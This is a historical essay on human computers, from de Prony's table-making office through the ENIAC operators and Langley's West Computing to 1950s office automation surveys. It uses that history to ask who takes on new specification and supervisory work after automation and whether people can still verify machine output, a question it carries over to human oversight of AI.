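# Who instructs the machines after automation displaces a workforce, and whether they can still oversee them

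## The question and the division of labor among human computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person employed to calculate by hand or with a desk calculator. These human computers produced the tables that navigators, astronomers, insurers and gunners relied on. When electronic machines took over the arithmetic, they created new work for people, who had to tell the machines what to calculate, run them, and check their answers. Similar work appears whenever a machine takes over a job. Who gets the new work, and whether those people know enough about the old work to judge the machine, are long-standing questions in the history of technology. They now matter in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies and lawmakers count on people to supervise systems that do parts of the work of programmers, accountants and doctors.

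In the spring of 1945, about 80 women and three men were computing firing and bombing tables for the US Army at the Moore School of Electrical Engineering in Philadelphia. In a restricted part of the school, engineers were building ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to do those calculations. *The Women of ENIAC* (Fritz, 1996) includes an account by Lila Todd, who supervised one of the eight sections of human computers. Todd said that an army lieutenant called the supervisors together and asked each of them to name one person their section could spare for the new machine. The supervisors could not name themselves, because the regular work had to go on. Six women became ENIAC's first programmers. By Todd's account, the selection excluded the people with the most responsibility for the existing work.

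### Mathematicians, planners and computers

Whether a human computer could move to working with the machine depended a good deal on how much of the calculation that person had seen. Some offices showed their computers very little of it, and the best-known case is the French project of the 1790s under Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who directed the national land survey. The new metric system divided the quarter circle decimally, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless, and the government wanted replacements on a monumental scale. De Prony could not have finished the job in his lifetime by the old methods. He happened to look at Adam Smith's chapter on pin-making, which gave him the idea to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins", as he put it in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an address to the French Academy of Sciences in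 1824.

De Prony split the staff into three groups. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas and worked out a few fundamental numbers. Seven or eight calculators trained in analysis turned the formulas into figures and wrote the top line of each sheet. Then 70 or 80 people who needed only addition and subtraction filled in the other 99 lines, each doing 900 to 1,000 sums a day. But pay lists from the survey office suggest there were probably no more than 20 or 25 computers at any one time. The office produced about 2.3 million numbers, at most one in a hundred from a formula and the rest by adding and subtracting, and calculated everything twice. De Prony also remarked that the computers with "the most limited intelligence" produced the cleanest sheets, but this was his impression as director and no counts support it.

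Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who spent years trying to build a calculating engine, saw that a machine could replace the third and lowest group. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, Babbage (1832) also explained that dividing the work saves money because the employer buys only as much skill as each step needs and no longer pays an accomplished mathematician to do sums. He expected that once an engine did the third group's work, mathematicians would look for better ways of putting formulas into numbers for it. In his comparison with a cotton mill, the second group goes on supervising the machines and the people who tend them. The new work thus goes to people who already ranked above the displaced workers. Babbage did not discuss what would happen to the third group.

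Few computing offices were as strictly layered as de Prony's, which is better read as one end of a range. In the eighteenth century, the computers of Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables for navigators, worked at home from written rules, and each completed a whole month of positions. Daston (2017) writes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that a second person, the "anti-computer", helped to check each month's work and a "comparer" set the results side by side. Grier (1998) reports in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* that before 1938 most computing groups employed well-educated assistants who could work on their own.

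The Mathematical Tables Project, which opened in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed, divided its labor much as de Prony had. It grew to about 450 people, according to NIST's *Prehistory* (2022), a history from the US standards institute. A planning committee under the mathematician Gertrude Blanch devised the methods and wrote the worksheets. Most of the computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all the division. A separate group checked for errors, according to *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short account from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

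Kathleen McNulty joined the wartime computing room in Philadelphia in 1942 with a mathematics degree, but she had never heard of numerical integration, the technique the job required. She told Fritz that the textbook hardly helped and that she understood the work only when somebody took her through it step by step on a large columned sheet. The army graded the job "subprofessional," but her description of it, which Light (1999) quotes in *When Computers Were Women*, goes well beyond adding. The computer worked out the shell's position every tenth of a second, using an equation with about fifteen multiplications and a square root. Near the speed of sound, where the shell wobbled, she might cut the interval to a hundredth of a second. Every four lines she checked the figures with Simpson's rule, which estimates the area under a curve from a few evenly spaced points and so gave her a second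 way to calculate the same total.

These women followed somebody else's method, but they checked their own results and had a fair idea of what the numbers stood for. That put them much closer to the planners than de Prony's third group had been. As the supply of mathematics graduates ran out, the army took women with other degrees and then high-school graduates, and trained them in classes, so even women working in the same room differed in how close they were to the planners.

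### A computing plan, worked through

Babbage used a table of squares to show readers without mathematics how addition alone can build a table. The method rests on differences. The squares are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Subtract each from the next and the results are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Subtract again and the result is always 2. (In symbols, (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which grows by 2 each time n grows by 1.) A planner who knows this can write out a sheet for a computer who does not:

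1. Copy the top line: square 1, first difference 3, second difference 2.
2. Add the square and the first difference on the last finished line. Write the sum as the next square.
3. Add 2 to the first difference on the last finished line. Write the sum as the next first difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until line 100 is full, then hand in the sheet.

| Line | Square | First difference | Second difference |
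|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (supplied) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

The person filling in the sheet never multiplies and need not know that these are squares. Logarithms take more columns, and no column of their differences stays exactly constant, so the figures drift from the true values as the additions go on. De Prony's second group therefore had to supply a new starting line for every sheet.

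Like a computer program, the instructions had starting values, places to store intermediate results, a step that repeated, and a condition for stopping. Those at the Mathematical Tables Project even had a branch, where the next step depends on the data. The project's human computers did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote in black and red pencil. A sign on the wall said that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. For one of each, the instruction was to "hand the sheets to Group 2", presumably people who could subtract.

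To make a machine imitate a human computer, the mathematician Alan Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), "one has to ask him how it is done". In the next step, programming, somebody rewrites the answer as a table of instructions for the machine. Turing does not specify here who does the rewriting. It could be the human computer, or somebody who interviews the human computer once and never needs to come back.

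The sheet also shows which mistakes different people can catch. Suppose a computer writes 10 instead of 9 as the first difference on line 4. The square on line 5 comes out as 26, one too large, and the error grows by one with each line, so line 100 reads 10,096. A second computer working separately would almost certainly get 10,000, and comparing the two sheets would expose the mistake. But if the planner wrote 4 instead of 3 in the top line, both computers would produce 1, 5, 11, 19 and 29, and their sheets would agree. Doing the work twice catches errors in carrying out the plan, but an error in the plan itself has to be found by someone who knows what the numbers should be.

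### Counting who moved up

Specification work means deciding and writing down what the machine should do, which includes planning, programming and now instructing AI systems. Supervisory work means watching the machine run, checking its results and stepping in when it fails. De Prony's second group did both kinds of work, but with people instead of machines.

Specification and supervision include three roles that are easily confused. A planner decides how to solve the problem and in what order. A coder translates the finished plan into the notation that a particular machine accepts. An operator loads the job, runs the machine and watches for trouble. Planning and coding are specification work, while operating is mostly supervisory. The roles differ greatly in how much a person gets to decide, and a coder working from a detailed plan may have little more say than the people who filled in de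 Prony's sheets. Job titles don't reliably show which role someone had. Light points out that the ENIAC women were called "operators," though their work was what people now call programming.

Machines can greatly increase the amount of planning. Around 1930 Leslie Comrie, the superintendent of the *Nautical Almanac*, brought in adding machines and punched-card equipment. Before that, Daston found, the superintendent could tell one experienced man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive copy for the printer four or five months later. With the machines, six or seven people shared the job and worked from perhaps 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Comrie estimated that preparation now took 20 or 30 percent of the whole effort. He was explaining to the Admiralty why the almanac was a year behind schedule, so he had no reason to make the figure small. Even with the added preparation, the new methods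 were at least a fifth cheaper. Supervision took effort too. Psychologists who studied calculating-machine operators on the French railways in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation and concluded that nobody could keep up the necessary attention for long without rest.

A domain expert is someone skilled in the work itself, such as ballistics, accounting or medicine, rather than in the machine. Displaced workers are people whose tasks a machine has taken over, whether or not they lost their jobs. Only some of them are domain experts. For example, an engine that replaced de Prony's third group would have displaced people who could add and subtract, but left the experts on logarithms in their posts.

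Two fractions describe how displaced workers fare, and people often quote one as if it were the other. The displaced workers' share of new jobs is the fraction of new specification and supervisory jobs that they fill. The move-up rate is the fraction of displaced workers who get one of those jobs. Suppose a machine takes over the work of 1,000 human computers and creates 10 new jobs, 8 of which go to those human computers. Their share of the new jobs is 80 percent. Their move-up rate is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8 percent. Although 992 of them did not get one of the new jobs, a visitor who saw only the machine room would conclude that the human computers had become programmers.

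The gap can run the other way. If the same 1,000 people lose their tasks while the new field grows to 5,000 jobs, and 500 of them get in, their share is only 10 percent but half of them have moved up. In general:

move-up rate = displaced workers' share × (new jobs ÷ displaced workers)

The number of new jobs limits how many displaced workers can move into them. De Prony's office had about ten human computers for each planner. If an engine had replaced the computers and doubled the number of planning jobs, at most about one in ten computers could have become planners, however able they were and however fair the selection.

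The two fractions also require different evidence. Calculating the share takes only a staff list from the machine room and the earlier careers of the people on it. Calculating the move-up rate takes a list of everyone whose task disappeared and some record of where each of them went, which employers seldom had reason to keep. Histories based on the memories of people who moved up are therefore much better evidence that such moves were possible than of how often they happened.

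### Four answers, and a second question

There are four competing views on who gets the new work. The most hopeful is that displaced workers move up into it, because they already understand the problem and lose only the tedious part of the work. A darker view is that it goes to managers or to a new profession of specialists. The best-known version of this view is Harry Braverman's thesis that employers use machinery to separate planning from doing. A third view is that younger and better-educated newcomers take it, since hiring people already trained for the machine can be easier than retraining the old staff. The fourth is that there is no general rule, and the outcome in each case depends on the design of the machine, the bargaining strength of the workers and the law.

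Comrie's office fits none of these answers neatly. The superintendent did the planning, as the second answer predicts. Half a dozen unmarried women who had passed a competitive examination ran the machines, replacing outside workers such as retired staff, clergymen and teachers. The women were newcomers, but Comrie wanted them because they cost less than "the old-time highly-paid computers", and two of them needed three months of private tuition each. Rules also restricted which jobs women could hold. The British Civil Service would not hire married women, and the superintendent recommended keeping the top two posts for men. In the United States, Light notes, the War Department in 1942 classed every military job that involved supervising men as unsuitable for women. Because even the best computer could be barred from some of the jobs above hers if she was a woman, anyone counting who moved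 up has to specify which jobs they mean.

The second question is whether people who know the old work can still check the machine. Knowing who got the new job does not answer it, because verification capacity, the ability of the available people to tell whether a machine's output is right, may belong to someone who never uses the machine. In Comrie's office it belonged partly to two brothers named Daniels, the only staff members trusted to proofread the tables. The superintendent judged them too set in their habits to use the machines and unsuited by temperament to supervise anyone. The almanac depended on their proofreading, and the new system had no obvious way of training their successors.

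Such capacity can decline in two ways. People may lose a skill through lack of use (deskilling), or fail to acquire it because a machine did the work while they were in training (never-skilling). The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge addressed deskilling when she argued that automation leaves people the hardest interventions while taking away their practice. Both can weaken human oversight of AI, meaning arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. Anyone who can multiply can spot an error in the top line of a table of squares, but checking a shell trajectory required numerical integration, which McNulty learned because the army needed the sums done by hand.

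## Archives on the human computers who became programmers

The first people to run ENIAC came from the computing rooms that the machine would eventually make unnecessary. During the Second World War, the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, recruited about 200 women to calculate firing tables, some at Aberdeen and others at the Moore School in Philadelphia. In the summer of 1945 it picked six of them to operate ENIAC. Their letters and interviews, along with army papers and the machine's log, make them an unusually well-documented group of displaced workers.

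### Six out of two hundred

Human computers filled all six of the first operator jobs, but only 3 percent of the roughly 200 women working as computers got one.

The 3 percent rate depends on who is counted. Light's figure of 200 includes members of the Women's Army Corps, about 60 of whom took mathematics courses at the Moore School. Fritz believes the army never considered them for ENIAC, probably because it was about to discharge them. Without those 60, the rate is about 4 percent. It is about 7 percent for the 83 people in the Philadelphia unit alone, and 6 percent if the pool was nearly 100, as a U.S. Army article reports. On all of these counts, more than 90 percent were not chosen for ENIAC.

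The other computers did not lose their jobs as soon as ENIAC started. In November 1945 the army moved the Philadelphia unit to Aberdeen, and Lila Todd, the section supervisor, recalled that few of her colleagues chose to go. Ruth Rauschenberger went and worked on bombing tables until 1950, when she left to raise a family. The laboratory was still hiring people to calculate firing tables by hand in July 1946. ENIAC did little work at first. Haigh and Priestley report in *Working on ENIAC* that in December 1947 it spent two hours a week on production, while checking and repairing the hardware took about half its time.

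Meanwhile the war had ended. Light found an army memorandum on how the laboratory would let people go. She also notes that by 1946 the National Bureau of Standards, another large employer of human computers, had filled most of its computing vacancies with male veterans. Many of the women probably lost or left their jobs because of the end of the war, marriage or the move to Maryland, before the machine could replace them.

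Fritz names three more members of the Philadelphia unit who were left behind in 1945 but later worked on ENIAC at Aberdeen: Helen Greenman, Marie Bierstein and Todd, who had to wait until 1951. That brings the total to at least nine, or between 4 and 5 percent of the 200. Others may have become programmers for different employers, but nobody has traced them.

### Conflicting accounts of the selection

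Herman Goldstine, the army's liaison officer at the Moore School, told Light decades later that he had assigned "six of the best computers" to the machine. Todd remembered the army asking supervisors whom they could spare. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jean Bartik* (2008) contains a third version. Bartik, then Betty Jean Jennings, answered an announcement and was one of about 13 applicants for five places. She later learned that the army had already settled on four people.

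Bartik told Fritz that Goldstine asked at her interview what she knew about electricity, then explained that he really wanted to know whether she was afraid of it. She was named second alternate. Greenman, who had won the fifth place, did not want to give up a good apartment to live at Aberdeen, and the first alternate did not want to cut short a vacation, so Bartik got the job after about two months of calculating trajectories. "Luck beats brains," she said. The army added the sixth woman, Frances Bilas, a few weeks later.

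These accounts could be partly compatible, since supervisors may have put forward some candidates while others volunteered. But they make it unlikely that the army ranked its computers and took the top six. The rule against choosing supervisors may also have been loosely applied. Fritz describes Greenman as a supervisor, and both Bilas and Kathleen McNulty had been in charge of shifts on the differential analyzer, a mechanical device that calculated trajectories faster but less accurately than people did.

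Where the army did apply the rule, it passed over some of the people best prepared for the work. *Women Were First Computer Programmers* (Women's eNews, 2012) reports that senior women with college mathematics had been drawing up the "plans of computation" that other human computers carried out. ENIAC would need a great deal of this kind of specification work.

### From the worksheet to the machine

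The recruits spent June and July 1945 at Aberdeen learning to wire the punched-card equipment that would feed ENIAC and print its results. When they came back to Philadelphia, they had no office, no teacher and no security clearance to see the machine. Project staff gave them block diagrams and told them to work out how it ran. Bartik and Betty Snyder took over an empty classroom and were puzzling over the accumulator, a unit that stored a ten-digit number and added to it, when John Mauchly walked in. Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two principal designers, had come to check whether construction upstairs was bringing down the ceiling. His office was next door, and he answered their questions from then on.

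In 1945 the operators programmed ENIAC by plugging in cables to carry pulses between units and setting switches to fix what each unit did when a pulse arrived. Someone who had filled in computing sheets would have recognized most of the parts. Twenty accumulators held the running figures, much as the columns of a sheet did. Banks of switches called function tables stored the air resistance on the shell, which a human computer would have looked up in a printed table. A unit called the master programmer repeated a series of steps, like the instruction on a sheet to carry on until line 100. But several units could work at once, so the women also had to plan the timing, which nobody working down a sheet had to do.

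Bartik told the Computer History Museum that all six ENIAC programmers already knew how to calculate a trajectory, so they had only the machine to learn. She was equally sure that experience with the differential analyzer had not helped, though she had no such experience herself, unlike McNulty and Bilas.

Hand computation was most valuable for testing. Ruth Lichterman and Marlyn Wescoff, who was said never to make a mistake, spent a very long time working out one trajectory in exactly the order ENIAC would follow, writing down what each accumulator should contain at every stage. Once the program was on the machine, the women could stop it halfway and compare its figures with their own. If the figures agreed, the fault was in the second half. If not, it was in the first. They then divided the suspect half in the same way. In a run of 1,024 steps, ten comparisons are enough to find the first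 wrong step, provided the error does not cancel itself out later.

Bartik said this method let the women trace a fault in minutes to one of ENIAC's roughly 18,000 vacuum tubes. The engineers had test programs for their own units but none for the whole machine. The women could provide one because they still knew how to do the work without ENIAC.

Bartik and Snyder's program had one error left before ENIAC's public demonstration on February 15, 1946. It did not stop when the simulated shell reached the ground, so ENIAC kept calculating the shell's path below the surface. Arithmetic alone would not have exposed the error, but Bartik and Snyder saw it because they knew what the numbers stood for. The next morning, Snyder fixed it by changing one switch on the master programmer.

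Homé McAllister, who moved to ENIAC from hand computing after the war, had a similar experience when a program that analyzed tracking data from a V-2 rocket became erratic. She and her colleagues eventually discovered that the rocket had flown much higher than anyone had told them it would, and they had to add branches to the program to handle this.

### Who set the problems

ENIAC's first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Two physicists from Los Alamos, Stanley Frankel and Nicholas Metropolis, planned it with help from Mauchly, Goldstine and Goldstine's wife Adele, a mathematician who had taught many of the human computers. On the day they put it on the machine, each of the six women stood at a unit and set its switches as Goldstine read out the plan. Light says that the women programmed the physicists' problem into the machine, but Bartik told Fritz that they worked only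 as operators, setting switches and connecting cables.

The women could find a dead tube during that run, but the equations were secret, and they could hardly judge whether the answer made physical sense. With trajectories they could do both, so the same people on the same machine could verify much less once the problem changed.

Bartik thought the project had originally expected scientists to program every problem themselves and hand it to the women to plug into ENIAC. The machine proved too complicated for that, and the women took on more of the planning. McNulty worked with the British physicist Douglas Hartree on an airflow problem, and Bartik worked with Adele Goldstine on shock waves. The scientists still chose the questions and supplied the equations, while the women helped work out how ENIAC could solve them.

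### Were they the first programmers?

Light argues that newspapers and historians overlooked this work because women did it and the army classed it as clerical. The War Department's press releases credited engineers and officers. The *New York Times* marveled that ENIAC had solved a problem in 15 seconds, but did not mention the time women had spent setting it up. Light also thinks it would be hard to call the episode deskilling, since the six came to understand the electronics as well as the mathematics. That describes the six well, but it leaves open what happened to everyone else's skills.

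Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley, who wrote the history *ENIAC in Action* with Crispin Rope, agree that the work took great skill, but they object to calling the six women "the first programmers". In *Innovators Assemble*, published in Communications of the ACM, they point out that the army hired the women as operators and that they spent most of their time with the machine operating it. The women did not write the first set-ups either. Arthur Burks, one of the engineers, had drawn up detailed plans for the trajectory problem by the end of 1943, and his work shaped the design of the master programmer. McNulty was delighted to realize that this unit could repeat parts of the calculation, but the designers had built it to do that.

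Some of the disagreement is over the word "programmer". Programming became a separate job only in the mid-1950s, and the ENIAC women did work that was later divided among programmers, machine operators and keypunch clerks. Haigh and Priestley's more serious complaint is that people who honor the six only as programmers are accepting the old view that operating a machine is lowly work.

Their evidence also changes the share of the new jobs that went to former computers. Former computers filled every operator post, but if the new jobs include all the early planning of ENIAC runs, then Burks, Frankel and Metropolis must be counted too, and the former computers' share falls to about two-thirds.

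The share of former human computers was probably lower still in the next group. In March 1947 the Moore School set up a team of five under contract to the Ballistic Research Laboratory, and Haigh and Priestley think these were probably the first people hired specifically to program. Bartik led the team. The army had recruited her and other operators from its computing rooms less than two years earlier, but she told Fritz that she intended to hire recent college graduates and train them. If all four of the others fitted that description, former human computers held one job in five.

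Planning and operating soon became separate jobs as well. From 1948 ENIAC took its instructions as numerical codes, so nobody had to move the cables for each new problem. That year Klára von Neumann wrote a program of about 800 instructions to simulate a nuclear chain reaction, and operators set her codes on switches. People still checked code by hand. Notes on her listing record a "paper run", in which somebody worked through the code step by step with a pencil.

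### Grades and later careers

The army hired the women at a subprofessional grade and told them that only men could have professional ratings. In November 1946 it gave professional ratings to many of the women it then employed, according to the U.S. Army article. Light says that operating paid slightly better than other clerical work. When the laboratory later considered raising the grade of the ENIAC posts, Bierstein, who had studied French and Spanish at college, had to take university mathematics courses to qualify for the job she was already doing.

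Fritz collected what the six had studied and what they did next:

| Operator | College subject | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Kathleen McNulty | Mathematics | Went to Aberdeen with ENIAC in 1947; soon left to marry |
| Frances Bilas | Mathematics | Went to Aberdeen; resigned in 1948 before the birth of her first child |
| Ruth Lichterman | Mathematics | Went to Aberdeen; left to marry after about two years |
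| Marlyn Wescoff | Social studies and English | Resigned in December 1946 to marry |
| Betty Jean Jennings (Bartik) | Mathematics | Led the 1947 programming team; joined a computer company in 1948; stopped in 1951 and returned as an editor in 1967 |
| Betty Snyder (Holberton) | Journalism | Went to Aberdeen; joined the same company in 1947; worked in computing until 1983 |

For most of them, the new job lasted only a few years. Snyder was the exception, and the programming pioneer Grace Hopper called her the best programmer she had known. Fritz's article describes one other long career, that of Todd, whom the army had ruled out in 1945. She programmed a series of machines at Aberdeen and retired in 1979.

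### West Computing at Langley

Human computing lasted longer at Langley, the Virginia laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became part of NASA in 1958. Smithsonian magazine's *"Hidden Figures" and Human Computers* describes a memorandum that a visitor from an aircraft company wrote there in 1942. Langley's engineers had once processed their own wind-tunnel measurements, and they admitted that the women computers now did this work faster and more accurately. The women read the pressure gauges, smoothed and plotted the data, and knew how to organize the calculations. They earned $1,440 or $1,620 a year, which was low but more than typists earned.

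In 1943 Langley began hiring black women and placed them in a segregated unit called West Area Computing. Dorothy Vaughan, a former mathematics teacher, headed it from 1949. Engineers asked for her advice on whom to put on a project, and often wanted her to do the hardest calculations herself, according to NASA's *Dorothy Vaughan* (2016), a short biography by Margot Lee Shetterly. Vaughan also helped compile a handbook of algebraic methods for mechanical calculators. Like the senior women in Philadelphia, she was doing something close to specification work before she had an electronic computer to program.

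When NACA became NASA in 1958, it abolished the segregated units, so automation alone does not explain why West Computing closed. Vaughan and "many" of her former staff joined a new, integrated division for electronic computing, where she became an expert in Fortran, a programming language for scientific work. Shetterly's biography does not say how many women were still in West Computing then, or how many moved to the new division. Calculating the share who moved up would require both numbers, and would also mean following the women who had left earlier, such as Mary Jackson, who became an engineer.

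In the 2016 film *Hidden Figures*, Vaughan teaches herself Fortran and then trains her staff, who move into the machine room together. Neither Shetterly's biography nor NASA's *Dorothy J. Vaughan* mentions her teaching the language, though the NASA account says that she encouraged all the computers to advance their careers. She may well have helped colleagues to learn. It is better documented that Vaughan, who had been a manager for nine years, sought another management post at Langley after 1958 and never got one. She lost rank in the same move that gave her a new skill, so a count of computers who became programmers would include her as a success without showing the lost rank.

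### Katherine Johnson's check

Katherine Johnson, another veteran of West Computing, carried out the best-known human check on an electronic computer. In February 1962 John Glenn was about to become the first American to orbit the Earth, on a path that electronic computers had calculated. According to Smithsonian magazine, the film Hidden Figures shows Glenn asking for Johnson to verify the figures before he flies. Johnson remembered such a request, and recalled putting the same numbers through the same equations on a desk calculator. The film's timing is harder to believe, because she finishes while Glenn waits to launch, whereas a single shell trajectory had taken 30 to 40 hours by hand at the Moore School.

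Johnson could check the machine's figures because she had learned to calculate before machines took over the work. Her answer mattered because, by her account, Glenn wanted it before he would fly. But running the same equations again could not have exposed a mistake in the equations themselves. Catching such a mistake would have taken knowledge of orbits as well as skill with a calculator. Because her figures agreed with the machine's, the episode doesn't show how often a check like hers would catch a real mistake.

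### The people missing from the archives

Most of this evidence comes from women who went from calculating by hand to working on ENIAC. Fritz drew on ten women's own accounts, and at least eight of them had worked on ENIAC, while only about one in twenty of all the wartime computers are known to have done so. Fritz chose Rauschenberger to represent the many who calculated trajectories but never worked on ENIAC, and her account fills one paragraph.

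The accounts also date from about 50 years after the events. Bartik placed the start of the Los Alamos run in October 1945. ENIAC in Action's *ENIAC Errors in Isaacson's The Innovators*, a list of corrections by Haigh, Priestley and Rope, puts it in December, based on the machine's log. Witnesses disagreed about who deserved credit for the 1946 demonstration. Goldstine wrote that he and Adele had prepared the problems for it, with some help on the simpler ones. Bartik insisted that she and Snyder had programmed the trajectory. Light and Fritz accept Bartik's version, and her detailed memory of the shell that would not stop makes it convincing, but everyone involved had a reputation to defend.

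The women who built ENIAC are even harder to find. They threaded the wire and soldered about half a million joints, but in 1996 Fritz did not know any of their names. Haigh later went through accounting and personnel records and identified about 50 who had worked on the machine in 1944 alone. In 2016 he told an audience that all he could do for them was make them a footnote to history, The Pennsylvania Gazette reported. His method could still help researchers find the human computers, since payrolls include people whether or not anyone later interviewed them.

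## Government surveys of who got the first office computer jobs

The wartime records name many of the human computers who moved on to ENIAC but very few of those who did not. When offices began to buy computers in the 1950s, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead started with a list of everyone whose work was about to move to a computer, then used personnel records to find where each person was a year later.

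*Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960) covered 20 offices of private companies that had each been running a large computer for at least a year by mid-1957. Such a machine cost more than $1 million to buy or $25,000 a month to rent. The 20 offices accounted for more than half of the companies then using large computers for clerical work. Seven of the companies were insurers, and the rest included utilities, airlines and makers of chemicals, steel and aircraft. The offices first used their computers for bulk work such as payrolls and bills. All but one had already been doing this work largely on punched-card machines, so their clerks had seen mechanization before.

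The Bureau recorded each person's position and grade six months before the computer arrived and again a year after. Its lists included people who later quit, which makes it possible to calculate the share who moved up.

### Where the clerks went

Weinberg had usable records for 2,808 employees in 18 of the offices. Nearly half did routine clerical work such as posting and checking records. Almost two-fifths ran keypunches, tabulators and other office machines, and most of the rest were supervisors, managers or accountants.

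| One year after the computer arrived | Employees | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| In the same position | 1,498 | 53.3 |
| In a new position in the same unit | 552 | 19.7 |
| Moved to another clerical or office unit | 279 | 9.9 |
| Moved to the computer unit | 52 | 1.9 |
| Quit | 328 | 11.7 |
| Retired, died, on leave or discharged | 90 | 3.2 |
| Laid off | 9 | 0.3 |

The affected units shrank by about a quarter, yet the companies laid off only nine people. Getting from the first feasibility study to normal running took nearly three years on average, which gave the companies plenty of time to prepare. Meanwhile managers stopped filling vacancies, the volume of paperwork grew, and many young women quit, presumably to keep house. One insurance company planned for this turnover by moving women, and men likely to be drafted, into the units it intended to computerize next, so that the change would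 disturb fewer of the people it regarded as permanent.

Nearly a third of those who stayed with their companies had risen a grade by the end of the year, and only 33 people had dropped one. Weinberg pointed out that some would have been promoted anyway, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. About 5 percent of supervisors, however, ended up doing more or less routine clerical or machine work, on the same pay but probably with less prestige.

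The bigger loss may have fallen on people the companies never hired. Between December 1953 and December 1957, total employment rose by 7 percent at the 17 offices with available figures, while clerical employment nationwide rose by about 15 percent. Several offices also cut part-time work. A study that starts from a list of existing employees cannot track people who would have been hired later if there had been vacancies.

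### Insiders and displaced workers

The 20 offices had 915 people in the new computer jobs, and had found more than 80 percent of them among their own employees. On that figure alone, the hopeful view that displaced workers move up looks right. But only 52 of the 915 came from the units whose work had gone onto the computer. The two measures are therefore:

displaced workers' share of new jobs = 52 ÷ 915 = 5.7 percent

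move-up rate = 52 ÷ 2,808 = 1.9 percent

About 690 of the jobs, three-quarters of the total, went to people who already worked for the company but whose tasks the computer had not affected. Reading "over 80 percent from within" as evidence that automation promotes the people it displaces therefore overstates displaced workers' share of the jobs by a factor of about fourteen.

Neither measure is exact. The 915 covers all 20 offices, while the 52 comes from the 18 with records of the affected units. The move-up rate also depends on who counts as displaced. More than half of the 2,808 kept the same position, so the computer may have taken little of their work. Among the 883 whose positions changed, the rate is 5.9 percent.

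The 20 computer units employed 915 people, a mean of about 46 each. Weinberg's summary gives the average as 29, but that is the median, according to a later chapter. Eighteen of the units had fewer than 50 people each. The size ranges in the bulletin imply that the other two had between 340 and 480 people combined, more than a third of all the new jobs, so hiring at those two companies strongly affects every percentage about who got the jobs. If those two were also the offices with no records of affected staff, the displaced workers' share in the remaining 18 could be as high as 12 percent.

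Unlike at ENIAC, a shortage of jobs does not explain why so few people moved up to computer jobs. The offices had enough new computer jobs for roughly a third of the people in the affected units.

Most companies opened the competition for computer jobs, especially programming jobs, to the whole office. The units whose work moved to the computer held about 5 percent of office staff and supplied about 7 percent of the people chosen from inside the company. Their staff were therefore only slightly more likely than other office workers to get a computer job.

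### Why accountants became programmers

About 70 percent of the new jobs were in planning and programming, 23 percent were in operating the equipment, and the rest were managerial. What people had done before mattered a great deal, and it mattered differently for each kind of job:

| Previous work | Planners and programmers (637) | Console operators (77) | Auxiliary equipment operators (132) |
|---|---|---|---|
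| Accounting and related professional work | 44% | 17% | 2% |
| Administration and supervision | 12% | 14% | 5% |
| Tabulating and keyboard machines | 4% | 31% | 50% |
| Posting, checking and filing | 9% | 17% | 18% |
| Other work in the company | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| Hired from outside | 22% | 12% | 14% |

People who had operated the old office machines tended to operate the new computers. The job of specifying what the computers should do went mainly to accountants, procedure analysts and people in related occupations.

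*Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958), a careers guide that the Bureau prepared with the Veterans Administration, describes how a programmer put a payroll on a computer. The programmer first found out how the office prepared the payroll, which could mean talking to staff at every level, then charted the operations in logical order and wrote hundreds or thousands of instructions from the chart. Much of the work companies were computerizing was accounting, so an accountant already knew a good part of what a programmer had to find out.

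Most personnel officials told the Bureau that business programmers needed to know accounting but not calculus. Most also wanted people who knew the company's procedures. One insurer said it chose programmers from its own staff because it wanted to keep promotions open to them and wanted people who understood life insurance and how the company worked.

These employers valued domain experts, but they looked for them among people who understood a whole procedure. A clerk who had posted entries for years might have seen only one step of it. Transfers from the affected units followed the same pattern. About 8 percent of the accounting and professional staff moved to the computer unit, compared with 3 percent of those on tabulating machines. The largest group was the 719 people who posted, checked and maintained records, and less than 0.5 percent of them moved. Babbage had expected much the same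 of a calculating engine.

### Tests, schooling and seniority

Fourteen offices gave aptitude tests to would-be programmers and analysts. Ten tested console operators, and three tested the people who would run printers and other auxiliary machines. One widely used test for programmers had three parts: completing series of numbers according to instructions, seeing relationships among geometrical figures, and solving arithmetic reasoning problems. Such tests measured how well people learned and gave no credit for years of clerical experience. Managers considered experience later, when they read the personnel records and interviewed those who had passed.

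Some offices had many more candidates than computer jobs. One office interviewed 125 employees for its first 10 jobs, and 50 of them passed the tests. A large insurance company tested more than 500 people for about 100 jobs. Since many of its candidates were middle-aged and had not been in a classroom for years, it promised that their managers would not see the scores. Other offices did not use tests, and some officials doubted that the available ones were reliable. A union official objected to testing at all, arguing that managers could already judge people by watching them work.

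Weinberg could not get figures on the people who applied and failed, so it is hard to say how many displaced clerks the tests kept out. Schooling probably played some part. In the computer units, 42 percent of the staff had finished college, compared with 7 percent in the affected units. Among people hired from outside, nearly 78 percent had. But a degree was not essential, since 37 percent of the computer staff had stopped at high school. A 46-year-old woman with two years of business school and 30 years at an insurance company rose from analyzing procedures at $128 a week to senior programmer at $180.

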